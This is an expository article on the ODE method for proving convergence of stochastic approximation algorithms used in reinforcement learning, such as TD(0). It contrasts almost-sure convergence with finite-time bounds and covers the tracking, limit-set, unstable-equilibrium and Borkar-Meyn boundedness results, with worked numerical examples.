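# The ODE method for stochastic approximation in reinforcement learning, and the gap between asymptotic convergence and finite-time guarantees

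## Stochastic approximation, reinforcement learning and two kinds of guarantee

Stochastic approximation is a family of methods for finding a zero of a function that can only be measured with noise. Each method starts with an estimate, takes a measurement there, moves the estimate a small distance in the direction the measurement indicates, and repeats, usually with smaller and smaller steps. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards while interacting with an environment, uses many algorithms of this form. The usual way to prove that they converge is the ODE method, which compares the noisy iterates with the solution of an ordinary differential equation (ODE). The proof establishes where the iterates end up, but not how many iterations they need to get close. Bounds on the error after a given number of iterations came much later for the main reinforcement learning algorithms,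 and required different arguments and often different assumptions.

### The Robbins-Monro recursion

The subject began with a problem about experiments. Robbins and Monro (1951), in *A Stochastic Approximation Method*, considered an experimenter who sets a level x and observes a random response with an unknown mean g(x). The experimenter wants the level θ at which the mean response equals a target α. One of their applications was the testing of doses, where each trial reveals only whether the subject responded, and the aim is the dose to which a given fraction of subjects responds. Their rule is

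x(n+1) = x(n) + a(n)[α − y(n)],

where y(n) is the response at level x(n) and a(n) is a positive step size. If the target fraction is one half, a response lowers the next dose by a(n)/2 and a failure to respond raises it by the same amount.

The running average is the simplest instance. Let x(n) be the average of the first n samples of a random variable with mean μ. When sample X(n+1) arrives, the new average is

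x(n+1) = x(n) + (1/(n+1)) [X(n+1) − x(n)].

If two samples average 5 and the third is 11, the new estimate is 5 + 6/3 = 7. Adding and subtracting μ inside the bracket turns it into (μ − x(n)) + (X(n+1) − μ). The first term depends only on the current estimate, points towards μ and vanishes there. The second has mean zero whatever the earlier samples were. The general recursion has the same two parts:

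x(n+1) = x(n) + a(n)[h(x(n)) + M(n+1)].

Here h is the mean field, the average update direction at a given parameter value, and M(n+1) is the noise. The noise is called martingale difference noise if its expected value, given everything seen so far, is zero. For the running average, h(x) = μ − x, and for the dose problem, h(x) = α − g(x).

Classical theory places two conditions on the step sizes:

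Σ a(n) = ∞ and Σ a(n)² < ∞.

The IIT Madras lecture notes *Stochastic approximation* (2025) motivate the step-size conditions with simple estimates. If the bracketed term never exceeds C in size and the steps sum to a finite number S, no iterate can be further than C·S from the starting point, so the recursion cannot reach a solution outside that radius. The first condition therefore requires the steps to have an infinite sum. If instead the step is a constant a and each sample brings fresh noise of variance σ², the variance of the estimate never falls below a²σ², so the estimate keeps fluctuating.

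That second argument shows only that the steps must shrink to zero. The condition on the squares is stronger and limits the total noise. When the noise terms are uncorrelated, the total weighted noise after iteration n has variance at most σ² times the remaining sum of squares. This bound goes to zero, so late noise cannot carry the estimate far away again. Steps of 1/n^η meet both conditions for any η above 1/2 and up to 1, which includes steps of 1/n.

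Robbins and Monro proved that the mean of (x(n) − θ)² goes to zero when the responses are bounded and g is nondecreasing with a positive slope at θ. They gave no rate and explicitly did not claim that the procedure was optimal, although their introduction names speed of convergence and ease of computation as the two things that determine whether such a method is of practical use. Three years later, Blum (1954) proved convergence on almost every individual run in *Approximation Methods which Converge with Probability one*.

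### Decision processes, policies and values

Reinforcement learning usually models the environment as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each transition, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the current state and action. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Under a fixed policy, the states form a Markov chain. Under suitable conditions, the probability that the chain is in state s approaches a limit d(s) that does not depend on the starting state, and d is called the stationary distribution. With finitely many states, it is enough that every state can reach every other and that the chain does not cycle through groups of states in a fixed order.

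There are two common ways to score a policy that runs forever. The discounted criterion multiplies the reward received t steps ahead by γ^t, for a discount factor γ below 1, and sums the results. A constant reward of 1 gives a total of 1/(1 − γ), or 100 when γ = 0.99. The average-reward criterion uses the long-run mean reward per step and has no discount factor.

The value function V(s) of a policy is the expected discounted sum of rewards from state s onward. (Under the average-reward criterion one sums the differences between each reward and the long-run average instead.) It satisfies the Bellman equation

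V(s) = E[ r + γV(s′) | s ],

where r is the next reward and s′ the next state. A user who knew the transition probabilities could solve this as a system of linear equations, one for each state. In reinforcement learning the user does not know them and sees only a stream of states and rewards. The number of states is often far too large for a table of values anyway. A common remedy is to use linear features: the estimate of V(s) is φ(s)ᵀw, where φ(s) is a short vector of numbers fixed in advance for each state and w is a vector of weights to learn. Usually no w reproduces V exactly. A guarantee that the weights approach their limit is therefore not yet a guarantee that the estimated values are right.

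### TD(0) as an instance of the recursion

Temporal difference (TD) learning, which Richard Sutton introduced in 1988, adjusts the weights after every transition. In its basic version, TD(0), the learner moves from s(n) to s(n+1), receives reward r(n+1), and computes

δ(n) = r(n+1) + γφ(s(n+1))ᵀw(n) − φ(s(n))ᵀw(n),

w(n+1) = w(n) + a(n) δ(n) φ(s(n)).

The quantity δ(n) is the difference between the old estimate for s(n) and a new one computed from the reward just received and the estimate for the next state. If the estimates were exactly V, the expected difference would be zero in every state, by the Bellman equation.

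To see that this is stochastic approximation, take the slightly more general form that Liu, Chen and Zhang (2025), in *The ODE Method for Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning with Markovian Noise*, use:

x(n+1) = x(n) + a(n)H(x(n), Y(n+1)),

with h(x) defined as the average of H(x, Y) over the stationary distribution of Y. For TD(0) the parameter x is w, and Y(n+1) is the transition just observed, that is, the old state, the reward and the new state. Collecting the terms that contain w gives

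H(w, Y) = rφ(s) − φ(s)[φ(s) − γφ(s′)]ᵀw.

This is linear in w, and so is its average, h(w) = b − Aw, where the vector b and the matrix A are fixed. TD(0) is meant to find the w at which Aw = b. Whether it converges to it depends on A and the noise.

TD(0) differs from the running average in its noise. Given the past, the current state s(n) is known, so the expected update averages only over what may follow s(n), while the mean field averages over all states. The noise H − h therefore has one part due to the random next transition, which has mean zero given the past, and another due to the current state, which does not.

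A chain with two states shows the size of the effect. Suppose it stays put with probability 0.9 at each step. In the long run it spends half its time in each state, but if it is in the first state now, it will be there one step later with probability 0.9, ten steps later with probability about 0.55 and twenty steps later with probability about 0.51. The updates therefore over-represent the first state for a while. A chain's mixing time is the number of steps it needs to get close to its stationary distribution from any starting state. Noise of this type is called Markovian noise. Bhandari, Russo and Singal (2018) write in *A Finite Time Analysis of Temporal Difference Learning With Linear Function Approximation* that the updates are "not only noisy, but can be severely biased". Many earlier analyses avoided the difficulty by assuming that each transition is an independent draw from the stationary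 distribution, which is not true for a learner that follows a single trajectory.

### Forms a guarantee can take

The recursion is meant to find a point x*, and e(n) is the distance between x(n) and x*. Almost sure convergence means that e(n) goes to zero with probability one. Liu, Xie and Zhang (2026) prefer it to the alternatives in *Almost Sure Convergence Rates of Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning* because it covers almost every sample path. Convergence in mean square, the form Robbins and Monro proved, means that E[e(n)²] goes to zero, where the expectation averages over all possible runs.

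Almost-sure convergence and mean-square convergence do not imply each other. Suppose the errors at different iterations are independent, and the error at iteration n is 1 with probability 1/n and 0 otherwise. The mean-square error is 1/n, which tends to zero, but because the sum of 1/n diverges, almost every run has an error of 1 infinitely many times. For the other direction, let U be a random number, uniform between 0 and 1, that is drawn once per run, and let the error at iteration n be n if n < 1/U and 0 otherwise. Every run eventually reaches zero and stays there, but the mean-square error at iteration n is n² · (1/n) = n, which grows without limit.

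Both of these describe a limit. A mean-square bound replaces the limit with an inequality, E[e(n)²] ≤ B(n), where B is an explicit function. A high-probability bound, also called a concentration bound, guarantees that P(e(n) ≤ B(n, δ)) ≥ 1 − δ for a chosen failure probability δ. Some versions hold for a single n, and stronger ones hold for all n in a range at once.

A mean-square bound B(n) always gives a high-probability bound through Markov's inequality, under which the chance that e(n) exceeds ε is at most B(n)/ε². But lowering the failure probability δ from 1/10 to 1/1000 at the same ε requires a mean-square bound a hundred times smaller. With direct concentration arguments, researchers aim for a factor that grows only with log(1/δ), which would be three here, but the error does not always have thin enough tails. Srikant and Ying (2019), in *Finite-Time Error Bounds For Linear Stochastic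 Approximation and TD Learning*, showed that with a constant step size the higher moments of the error may be infinite in steady state. *Concentration and Mean-Square Bounds for Contractive Stochastic Approximation* (2026) treats mean-square and high-probability bounds together, and *Concentration of General Stochastic Approximation Under Heavy-Tailed Markovian Noise* (2026) studies the case where the noise itself has heavy tails.

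Solving such a bound for n gives a sample complexity, which is a number of samples that suffices to bring a stated error measure to at most ε. For example, if E[e(n)²] ≤ C/n, then C/ε samples suffice for a mean-square error of at most ε.

### Where the waiting time stands

The two kinds of guarantee differ in the order of their quantifiers.

| | Almost sure convergence | Finite-time bound |
|---|---|---|
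| Statement | With probability one: for every ε > 0 there is an N such that e(n) ≤ ε for all n ≥ N | There are constants, and an explicit function B built from them, such that E[e(n)²] ≤ B(n) for every n in a stated range |
| What is chosen when | The run comes first and N afterwards, so N may differ from run to run | The constants come first and hold for the whole collection of runs |

In the left-hand column, N is inside the probability, so it is a random variable. It is finite on almost every run, but the statement puts no limit on its size. In the example with the random number U, the waiting time is about 1/U, which exceeds m with probability about 1/m and has an infinite expected value. The almost sure statement stays the same if the example is slowed down so that the error is 1 as long as U is below 1/ln n and 0 afterwards, yet about 7 per cent of runs then still have an error of 1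 after a million iterations, and about 3.6 per cent after a trillion.

Almost sure convergence implies that for every positive ε and δ there is a fixed N such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error stays below ε after step N. But it does not give the value of N or a formula relating N to the step sizes, the noise and the problem.

The result of Srikant and Ying for linear recursions with Markovian noise and a constant step a shows what such a formula looks like. Let τ be the mixing time, here the number of steps after which the expected update is within about a of its long-run value from any start. For every a below an explicit threshold and every n ≥ τ,

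E[e(n)²] ≤ C₁(1 − ca)^(n−τ) + C₂aτ.

The constants c, C₁ and C₂ depend on the mean field and on a bound on the random terms. C₁ also depends on the starting error. All three are fixed before the first sample arrives, but a user who does not know the environment may be unable to compute them, even though the bound is explicit. The first term is the effect of the starting error, which shrinks as n grows. After on the order of τ + (1/a) log(1/a) samples, it is at most of the same order as the second term. The second term does not vanish while a stays fixed, so the inequality holds at every n in its range but does not imply convergence.

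An almost sure convergence rate is a guarantee between asymptotic convergence and a finite-time bound. For a class of recursions with Markovian noise and steps proportional to 1/(n+1)^η, with η strictly between 1/2 and 1, Liu, Xie and Zhang proved that n^ζ e(n)² goes to zero with probability one for every ζ below 2η − 1. With η = 0.9, the squared error eventually stays below n^(−0.7) on almost every run. The exponent is known in advance, but the iteration after which the bound holds depends on the run.

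Either kind of guarantee may be useful in reinforcement learning. Someone who will train a system once and rely on that run can use an almost sure convergence theorem to rule out an algorithm that would diverge or cycle forever. Such theorems often hold under broad conditions and without knowledge of the mixing time. Someone with limited data needs to know, as Bhandari and colleagues ask, how much data a given accuracy requires and whether that amount can become extremely large on some problems. They call the ODE method a "somewhat coarse tool" for this because it does not show how sensitive an algorithm is to noise, nearly redundant features or the choice of step size. They also point out that practitioners often keep the step size constant and stop once the answer is good enough, so the iterates never reach the regime that a limit theorem describes.

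## How the iterates come to follow a differential equation, 1977 to 1999

Without its noise term, the recursion is x(n+1) = x(n) + a(n)h(x(n)). This is Euler's method for solving the differential equation dx/dt = h(x) numerically, which computes the slope at the current point, follows it for a time a(n), and repeats. Its result approaches the exact solution as the steps shrink. The ODE method extends this to the noisy recursion. Over many small steps the noise terms largely cancel while the slopes add up, so the iterates follow the differential equation more and more closely.

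Benaïm (1996), in *A Dynamical System Approach to Stochastic Approximations*, credits the method to Lennart Ljung's 1977 publication and to Harold Kushner and Dean Clark's 1978 book. Their classical result concerns a stable equilibrium x* of the ODE and a closed, bounded region from which every ODE solution leads to x*. If the steps go to zero at a suitable rate and the iterates keep returning to that region, they converge to x* with probability one.

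Robbins and Monro had relied on a one-dimensional setting in which the average update always points towards the target. In several dimensions, the mean field may send the iterates along a curved path that first leads away from x*, and a proof based only on the distance to x* then fails. The ODE method allows for such paths because one studies the deterministic equation with any suitable tools and checks separately that the noise averages out.

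### The assumptions

The usual list has changed little since. Katselis (2026), in *Occupation Measures in the ODE Method*, gives the first three of these conditions as standard:

1. The mean field is Lipschitz, which means that |h(x) − h(y)| ≤ L|x − y| for some constant L and all x and y.
2. The noise is martingale difference noise, and E[|M(n+1)|² | past] ≤ K(1 + |x(n)|²) for some constant K.
3. The steps are positive, with Σ a(n) = ∞ and Σ a(n)² < ∞.
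4. The iterates are bounded with probability one: sup |x(n)| < ∞.

The Lipschitz condition ensures that exactly one ODE solution starts from each point, and that two solutions starting a distance d apart are at most d·e^(Lt) apart after time t. The second condition allows the noise to grow with the iterate, as it does in TD(0), where the weights multiply the random features. If the iterates stay bounded, the noise variance does too.

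Boundedness differs from the other three because it concerns the algorithm's output, not its ingredients. Early users of the method assumed it. Borkar and Meyn (2000), in *The O.D.E. Method for Convergence of Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as a bottleneck in many practical cases and derive it from a second, rescaled ODE. It can be taken as given for the tracking argument. The bound may differ from run to run, as long as every run outside a set of probability zero has one.

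### The tracking proof

The iterates are indexed by a counter n and the ODE's solutions by a continuous time t, so the proof begins by assigning each iterate a time. Let t(0) = 0 and let t(n) = a(0) + … + a(n−1), the sum of the first n step sizes. This is the algorithmic time, the amount of ODE time that n Euler steps would cover. With a(n) = 1/(n+1), a thousand iterations cover about 7.5 units of it and a million cover about 14.4. Placing x(n) at time t(n) and joining neighbouring points with straight lines gives a continuous path u(t), which can be compared with solutions of the ODE. Because the step sizes have an infinite sum, u(t) is defined for all t ≥ 0.

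Borkar and Meyn cut the time axis into blocks and compare the iterates with an ODE solution that restarts at the beginning of each block. A single solution started at x(0) would be a poor comparison because the early steps are large, and the noise in them may throw the iterates far off that solution, possibly for good. For a fixed length T, a new block begins at the first t(n) more than T after the start of the previous one, so if no step exceeds 1, every block has a length between T and T + 1. If a block begins at iteration m, z(t) denotes the exact ODE solution within that block that starts from x(m).

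For an iteration n in the block, with all sums running from k = m to n − 1,

x(n) = x(m) + Σ a(k)h(x(k)) + Σ a(k)M(k+1),

z(t(n)) = x(m) + Σ a(k)h(z(t(k))) + D(n).

Here D(n) is the discretisation error, the amount by which Euler steps along z differ from the true integral of h. The gap between x(n) and z(t(n)) thus comes from the accumulated noise, from D(n), and from evaluating h at slightly different points in the two lines.

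Let S(n) be the total weighted noise before step n, Σ a(k)M(k+1) over all k < n. Each term has mean zero given the past, so S(n) is a martingale, a process whose expected next value, given the past, equals its current value. On a bounded path, the conditional variances of its increments are at most a constant times a(k)², and these have a finite sum. By the martingale convergence theorem, S(n) then converges to a finite limit with probability one. The largest value of |S(n) − S(m)| within a block therefore goes to zero for later and later blocks.

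The accumulated noise shrinks in later blocks, but the effect of the slopes does not. For example, let a(n) = 1/(n+1) and T = 1, and suppose the noise is uncorrelated with variance 1. A block that starts at iteration 1,000 ends near iteration 2,718. The noise accumulated over it has variance close to 0.63/1,000, so its standard deviation is about 0.025. For a block that starts at iteration 100,000, the standard deviation is about 0.0025. The steps in each block still add up to about 1, so a slope of constant size moves the iterate about equally far in both.

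Let C be the largest speed |h| that z can reach within a block. During a step of length a(k), z moves at most C·a(k), so by the Lipschitz condition its slope changes by at most L·C·a(k). Integrating over the step gives a discretisation error of at most L·C·a(k)²/2. The total error over a block is at most L·C/2 times the sum of the squared steps in it, and that sum goes to zero.

**The feedback.** Write g(n) for the gap |x(n) − z(t(n))|, and β for the largest noise and discretisation error in the block added together. Subtracting the two formulas gives

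g(n) ≤ β + L Σ a(k)g(k).

A gap that has already opened changes the slope and so widens itself. Gronwall's inequality limits the damage. In the worst case the inequality holds with equality at every n, and the bound then grows by a factor 1 + L·a(n) with each iteration. Since 1 + y ≤ e^y, the product of these factors over a block is at most e^(L(T+1)), and therefore

g(n) ≤ β·e^(L(T+1)).

The exponential factor can be very large, but it is the same for every block, while β tends to zero. So for any fixed T, the largest gap in a block tends to zero with probability one.

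### How much the noise may deviate from the standard assumptions

The argument used only one property of the noise, that its weighted sum over a stretch of algorithmic time T vanishes as the stretch moves to infinity. Kushner and Clark assumed this property directly. Their lemma is deterministic and applies to any single sequence with the property, so probability is needed only to show that almost every run has it.

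The separation is useful because the property is weaker than convergence of the whole noise sum. For independent inputs whose noise has a bounded moment of order q ≥ 2, Benaïm relaxes the condition on the steps to Σ a(n)^(1+q/2) < ∞. When q = 2, this is the familiar condition on the squares. When q = 4, the cubes need a finite sum, so steps of n^(−0.4) qualify even though their squares have an infinite sum and S(n) may not converge. Thoppe and Borkar (2019) also recover the Kushner-Clark conclusion without square-summable steps, by bounding how far the iterates stray from the ODE path.

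Markovian noise also fits. The two-state chain that stays put with probability 0.9 is small enough to show how. Label its states +1 and −1 and let the noise at iteration n be the current state Y(n). Given Y(n), the next state has mean 0.8·Y(n), so this is not martingale difference noise. But one can rewrite it as

Y(n) = 5[Y(n+1) − 0.8Y(n)] + 5[Y(n) − Y(n+1)].

The first bracket has mean zero given the past, so the martingale argument applies to it. The second is a difference between consecutive terms, so almost everything in it cancels in a sum with slowly decreasing weights a(k). What remains over a block is at most 2a(m) in size before the factor 5, and it goes to zero as the steps do. In general, finding such a decomposition means solving the chain's Poisson equation. The factor 5 is 1/(1 − 0.8), and it grows as the chain mixes more slowly, but any finite factor is enough for a limit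 theorem.

In reinforcement learning the parameter may also influence the chain, for example when it determines the policy. Borkar (2026), in *Stochastic approximation in non-markovian environments revisited*, covers this case by letting the transition probabilities be a Lipschitz function of x(n). For each fixed x the chain must have a unique stationary distribution, which may change with x.

### From tracking to convergence

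Tracking alone does not guarantee convergence, because the ODE is restarted at every block and small gaps could in principle carry the iterates anywhere. Stability of the equilibrium rules this out. Suppose that x* is a globally asymptotically stable equilibrium, meaning that every ODE solution tends to x* and solutions that start close to it stay close. Borkar and Meyn consider one bounded path, which lies in some closed and bounded region, and argue as follows.

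Let ε > 0 be the desired accuracy. By stability, there is a δ < ε such that every solution starting within δ of x* stays within ε of it forever. By attraction, there is a T such that every solution starting in the region is within δ/2 of x* from time T on. We use this T to cut the time axis into blocks. By the tracking result, the gap at the end of each block is at most δ/2 from some block on.

At the end of every block from that point on, the ODE solution has run for at least T units of time, so it is within δ/2 of x*. The iterate is within δ/2 of the ODE solution, and therefore within δ of x*. The next ODE solution starts from this iterate, so it stays within ε of x* throughout the next block. During that block, the iterates' distance from x* is at most ε plus the current gap between the iterates and the ODE solution. This gap tends to zero, so in the limit the iterates are at most ε from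 x*. Since ε was arbitrary, they converge to x*.

For h(x) = −x and a path that stays between −10 and 10, solutions shrink as e^(−t). With ε = 0.1, we can take δ = 0.08 because no solution moves away from zero. T must satisfy 10e^(−T) ≤ 0.04, so it must be at least about 5.5. δ and T come from the ODE and the region, while the block after which the gap stays below 0.04 depends on the noise in the particular run.

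### What the iterates can approach when there is no single attractor

Many mean fields have several equilibria, and some have solutions that cycle forever. In 1996 Benaïm asked whether the ODE still determines the long-run behaviour of the iterates without any assumptions about its dynamics. The question came from learning rules for neural networks whose mean field is not a gradient. His answer concerns the limit set of a run, which is the set of points that the iterates come arbitrarily close to infinitely often. If the run converges, its limit set is a single point.

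Since Benaïm's 1999 lecture notes, *Dynamics of stochastic approximation algorithms*, the standard form of the theorem has been that, with probability one, the limit set is a compact, connected, internally chain transitive invariant set of the ODE. A set is connected if it is in one piece, and invariant if the solution through each of its points stays in it for all past and future time.

Chain transitivity concerns paths that alternate between following the ODE for at least T units of time and jumping a distance less than ε. A set is internally chain transitive if such a path, or chain, can get from any point of the set arbitrarily close to any other without leaving the set, however large T is and however small ε is. This is the right notion because the tracking proof shows that a run is approximately such a chain. In each block the iterates stay close to an ODE solution for a time T, and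 at the restart the comparison solution jumps by the size of the gap between them. These jumps shrink to zero, so any region that the run keeps revisiting must be one in which chains can travel between its points.

If x* is a globally asymptotically stable equilibrium, the only set that qualifies is {x*}. Every closed, bounded invariant set contains x*, because solutions in it tend there. A path that starts near x* and follows the differential equation between jumps stays near x* if the jumps are small enough, so the set contains no other point. This recovers the convergence theorem of the last subsection.

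With several equilibria, the long-run behaviour of the iterates depends on what connects them. Suppose that the equilibria are isolated from one another and that some function V decreases along every solution that is not at rest. Stochastic gradient methods are the main example, with V the function to minimise. Small jumps between solutions can raise V slightly, but away from the equilibria V falls by more along the solutions themselves. A chain of solution segments joined by small enough jumps therefore cannot return to a starting point that is not an equilibrium. Benaïm concludes that the iterates converge to one of the equilibria. They cannot alternate between two equilibria forever, because with shrinking steps they would cross the space in between infinitely often, and the limit set would contain points there that are not equilibria.

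Without such a V, the iterates need not converge. For example, the flow given in polar coordinates by dr/dt = r(1 − r²) and dθ/dt = 1 spirals onto the unit circle from both sides. The two candidates for the limit set are the origin and the whole circle. Iterates that approach the circle travel round it indefinitely, and each turn takes 2π units of algorithmic time. With steps of 1/(n+1), the iteration count grows about 535-fold from one turn to the next. The iterates therefore complete little more than two turns in a million iterations, and a user could easily mistake the motion for slow convergence.

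A cycle can also form when solutions lead from one equilibrium to a second, then to a third and back to the first. The whole loop is chain transitive because a tiny jump at each equilibrium is enough to reach the next connecting solution. Benaïm proves that the iterates converge to an equilibrium if every solution converges both forwards and backwards in time, the equilibria are isolated and no such loop exists.

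His simplest example with a loop is a flow on a circle that runs clockwise everywhere except at two rest points. Every solution of the ODE converges to one of them, but the internally chain transitive sets are the two rest points and the entire circle, so the theorem does not exclude a run that circulates forever. The half circle from one rest point to the other is also invariant, but it is not internally chain transitive because returning to the first rest point within it would require moving against the flow. Benaïm also proves a converse, that every connected internally chain transitive set is the limit set of some sequence satisfying the Kushner-Clark conditions. Ruling out the full circle therefore requires a further assumption. He shows that if the steps shrink fast enough relative to the rate at which nearby solutions separate, each run eventually follows a single solution of the ODE,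 and so converges to a rest point on the circle.

### Why noise usually keeps iterates away from unstable equilibria

The limit set theorem applies to all equilibria alike, whether they attract or repel. Without noise, a recursion that starts exactly at a repelling equilibrium stays there, like a ball balanced on a hilltop. Noise should push it away. Robin Pemantle proved this in 1990 in *Nonconvergence to unstable points in urn models and stochastic approximations*, and Borkar's textbook *Stochastic Approximation: A Dynamical Systems View Point* covers the subject as the avoidance of traps.

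In one dimension, with steps of 1/n, the iterates have probability zero of converging to an equilibrium p from which h points away on both sides. The total noise remaining from iteration n on has a standard deviation of order n^(−1/2), so it has a fixed positive probability of carrying the iterate a distance of c·n^(−1/2) from p, for some small constant c. The drift then pushes the iterate further out, and the remaining noise, which is of the same order, has a fixed positive probability of failing to bring it back. So at every n, whatever has happened so far, the probability that the run will not converge to p exceeds some positive constant. But on a run that does converge to p, the conditional probability of convergence to p, given the first n iterates, must tend to one. These two facts would contradict each other if convergence to p had positive probability.

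The argument requires noise near p that keeps pushing the iterate in both directions and does not fade. If the noise is proportional to x, an iterate at zero stays at zero however unstable that point is. In higher dimensions, the usual version assumes that h is smooth, that the linear part of h at p is unstable, and that the noise does not die out along the unstable directions. Noise confined to directions in which p attracts would never dislodge the iterate.

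Equilibria that attract from one side and repel on the other are a borderline case. Pemantle (1991), in *When are touchpoints limits for generalized Pólya urns?*, studied them for an urn to which each draw adds a ball, red with probability f(x) when the share of red balls is x. The share follows a stochastic approximation with h(x) = f(x) − x and steps of about 1/n. Suppose that h is positive on both sides of p, so that the share drifts up towards p from below and away from it above, and that h(x) is roughly k(p − x) just below p. In ODE time t, the distance to p shrinks as e^(−kt), which is n^(−k) in iterations, while the noise still to come is of order n^(−1/2). If k is below 1/2, the share can converge to p, because it can approach so slowly that the remaining noise is too weak to carry it across. If k is above 1/2, the share cannot converge to p, because the noise eventually carries it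 above p and it escapes.

### An example with two stable equilibria

Let h(x) = x − x³, which is minus the derivative of V(x) = x⁴/4 − x²/2. V has two equally deep minima, at −1 and 1, and a local maximum at 0. An ODE solution that starts above 0 tends to 1, one that starts below 0 tends to −1, and one that starts at 0 stays there. Suppose the recursion starts at x(0) = 0, with step sizes 1/(n+1) and noise that is +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently at each iteration.

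This h is not Lipschitz on the whole line, but it is Lipschitz on the interval from −1.5 to 1.5, which the iterates of this run never leave. Bounded iterates are not guaranteed here. Started from 3 without noise, the same recursion goes to −21 and then to 4,599, while the ODE solution from 3 decreases to 1. Borkar and Meyn note that for polynomial mean fields of this kind, their rescaling has to change and part of the boundedness argument needs a separate proof.

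The function V decreases along every solution that is not at rest, so by Benaïm's theorem almost every run converges to −1, 0 or 1. The noise near 0 pushes both ways with constant strength, so by Pemantle's theorem the probability of converging to 0 is zero. Since the start, the noise and h are all symmetric, a run converges to −1 or 1 with probability one half each.

That last figure came from symmetry, not from the ODE, which would leave the iterates at 0. The position after the first iteration does not determine the final well either. If the first push is upward, x(1) = 1, and the ODE solution from there stays at 1 forever. But if the next four pushes are all downward, which happens in one in sixteen such runs, the iterates go to 0.5, 0.29, 0.11 and −0.07, crossing the hump. Crossing is much harder later in the run. An iterate at 1 at iteration 1,000 needs about 2,900 downward pushes in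 a row to reach 0 by the quickest route. Slower routes that include some upward pushes are also unlikely to succeed, because the remaining noise has a standard deviation of only about 0.03 in total. In practice, the early iterations determine the well, while the steps are large and the ODE is a poor guide.

For other starting points or skewed noise, symmetry no longer determines the probability of converging to each well. That probability depends on x(0), the first few steps and the distribution of the noise, none of which appear in the equation dx/dt = h(x). The depths of the wells do not determine which one a run converges to either. If we add 0.2 to h, the right-hand well becomes deeper, but both wells remain. Almost every run still converges to the bottom of one of them, and with this noise the shallower one has positive probability.

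## Keeping the iterates bounded: the Borkar-Meyn theorem of 2000 and its extensions

The tracking proof assumes that the iterates stay bounded, but reinforcement learning algorithms do not guarantee this. In TD(0), both the average update and the noise grow with the weights, so if the weights grew without limit, the proof could not show that the noise averages out.

A stable ODE does not rule this out, because the early steps may be too long for Euler's method. Take h(x) = −10x, steps of 1/(n+1) and no noise. The ODE solutions fall to zero quickly, yet the first four steps multiply the iterate by −9, −4, −7/3 and −3/2, which makes it 126 times as large. No later factor exceeds 1 in size, and the tenth is zero. Under the Lipschitz condition h grows at most linearly in x, and shrinking steps eventually correct such overshooting, unlike in the cubic example x − x³. But the condition does not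 settle whether noise that grows with x can keep pushing the iterates outwards.

Until 2000, the typical theorem assumed that the iterates were bounded, according to Vidyasagar (2022) in *Convergence of Stochastic Approximation via Martingale and Converse Lyapunov Methods*. Users had to prove boundedness themselves, and they had two main ways to do so.

### Lyapunov functions and projection

A Lyapunov function V is nonnegative, grows with the distance from x*, and does not increase along solutions of the ODE. The simplest candidate is the squared distance, V(x) = |x − x*|². If h is Lipschitz and the noise variance grows at most like |x|², expanding the square gives, for some constant K,

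E[V(x(n+1)) | past] ≤ (1 + Ka(n)²)V(x(n)) + Ka(n)² + 2a(n)(x(n) − x*)ᵀh(x(n)).

Suppose the last term is never positive, so that the mean field never points away from x*. Then V can grow in expectation only through the terms in a(n)², which have a finite sum. A convergence theorem of Robbins and Siegmund implies that, with probability one, V(x(n)) has a finite limit and the iterates are therefore bounded. The proof of boundedness does not use the condition Σ a(n) = ∞, which is needed only to show that the limit of V is zero. Vidyasagar traces this separate use of the two step-size conditions to a 1965 paper by Gladyshev.

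Finding V is difficult. Consider the two-dimensional mean field h(x) = A(x − x*) with x* = (0, 1), where A has rows (−1, 10) and (0, −1). Every ODE solution converges to x*, but the one that starts at the origin first moves out to about (−3.7, 0.6), so its squared distance to x* increases before it shrinks. Some other quadratic function always works for a linear h like this one, but there is no general method for a nonlinear h. Borkar and Meyn also point out that V may decrease only after the noise has averaged out over several updates, and that computing this average is usually infeasible.

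Projection avoids the search. After each update the algorithm replaces the iterate by the nearest point of a fixed bounded set, usually a ball:

x(n+1) = Π(x(n) + a(n)H(x(n), Y(n+1))).

The iterates are then bounded by construction, but they follow a different equation, dx/dt = h(x) + ξ(t). The reflection term ξ acts only on the boundary, where it cancels the part of h that points out of the set. If h points straight outwards at a boundary point, ξ cancels all of it, so the new equation has a rest point there even though h is not zero.

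The linear example has such a point when the iterates are projected onto the disc of radius 1.61 around the origin, which contains x* = (0, 1). At the boundary point (−1.6, 0.2), h is (−6.4, 0.8), four times the position vector, so it points straight outwards. This spurious rest point also attracts solutions of the projected equation. The one that starts at the origin reaches the circle at about (−1.6, 0.18), slides to (−1.6, 0.2) and stays there. Without the projection, the solution from the origin would leave the disc and later return to converge to x*.

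Every radius between 1 and about 2.55 creates an attracting rest point of this kind, and larger discs have none. Finding these numbers requires knowing A and x*, but the purpose of running the algorithm is to find x*. A very large ball is less likely to create such a point, but it lets the iterates move very far before the projection takes effect.

### The conditions of the theorem

Borkar and Meyn replaced the search for V with a second differential equation. For r ≥ 1 they define

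h_r(x) = h(rx)/r,

which evaluates the mean field at r times x and scales the result back down. Constants and other terms that grow more slowly than x fade as r increases, and the limit h_∞(x) keeps only the dominant growth. Their theorem uses two assumptions besides the usual step-size conditions, with no step larger than 1:

- **A1.** The mean field h is Lipschitz, the limit h_∞(x) exists for every x, and the origin is an asymptotically stable equilibrium of dx/dt = h_∞(x).
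- **A2.** The noise is martingale difference noise with E[|M(n+1)|² | past] ≤ K(1 + |x(n)|²).

Under these conditions, including the one on the rescaled ODE, Theorem 2.1(i) shows that the iterates stay bounded (sup |x(n)| is finite) with probability one from every starting point. Theorem 2.2 adds that if the original ODE, dx/dt = h(x), has a unique globally asymptotically stable equilibrium x*, the iterates converge to x* with probability one. For steps that do not shrink to zero, a companion result bounds the long-run mean square of the iterates.

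If h(x) = Ax + b, then h_r(x) = Ax + b/r and h_∞(x) = Ax. The origin is asymptotically stable for dx/dt = Ax exactly when A is Hurwitz, meaning that all its eigenvalues have negative real parts. A Hurwitz matrix is invertible, so the original ODE has a single equilibrium, −A⁻¹b, which attracts every solution. The Hurwitz condition therefore gives both boundedness and convergence. The matrix in the projection example has both eigenvalues equal to −1, so with noise satisfying A2 the unprojected recursion converges to (0, 1) with probability one from any starting point. For TD(0), where h(w) = b − Aw, the eigenvalues of A must instead have positive real parts.

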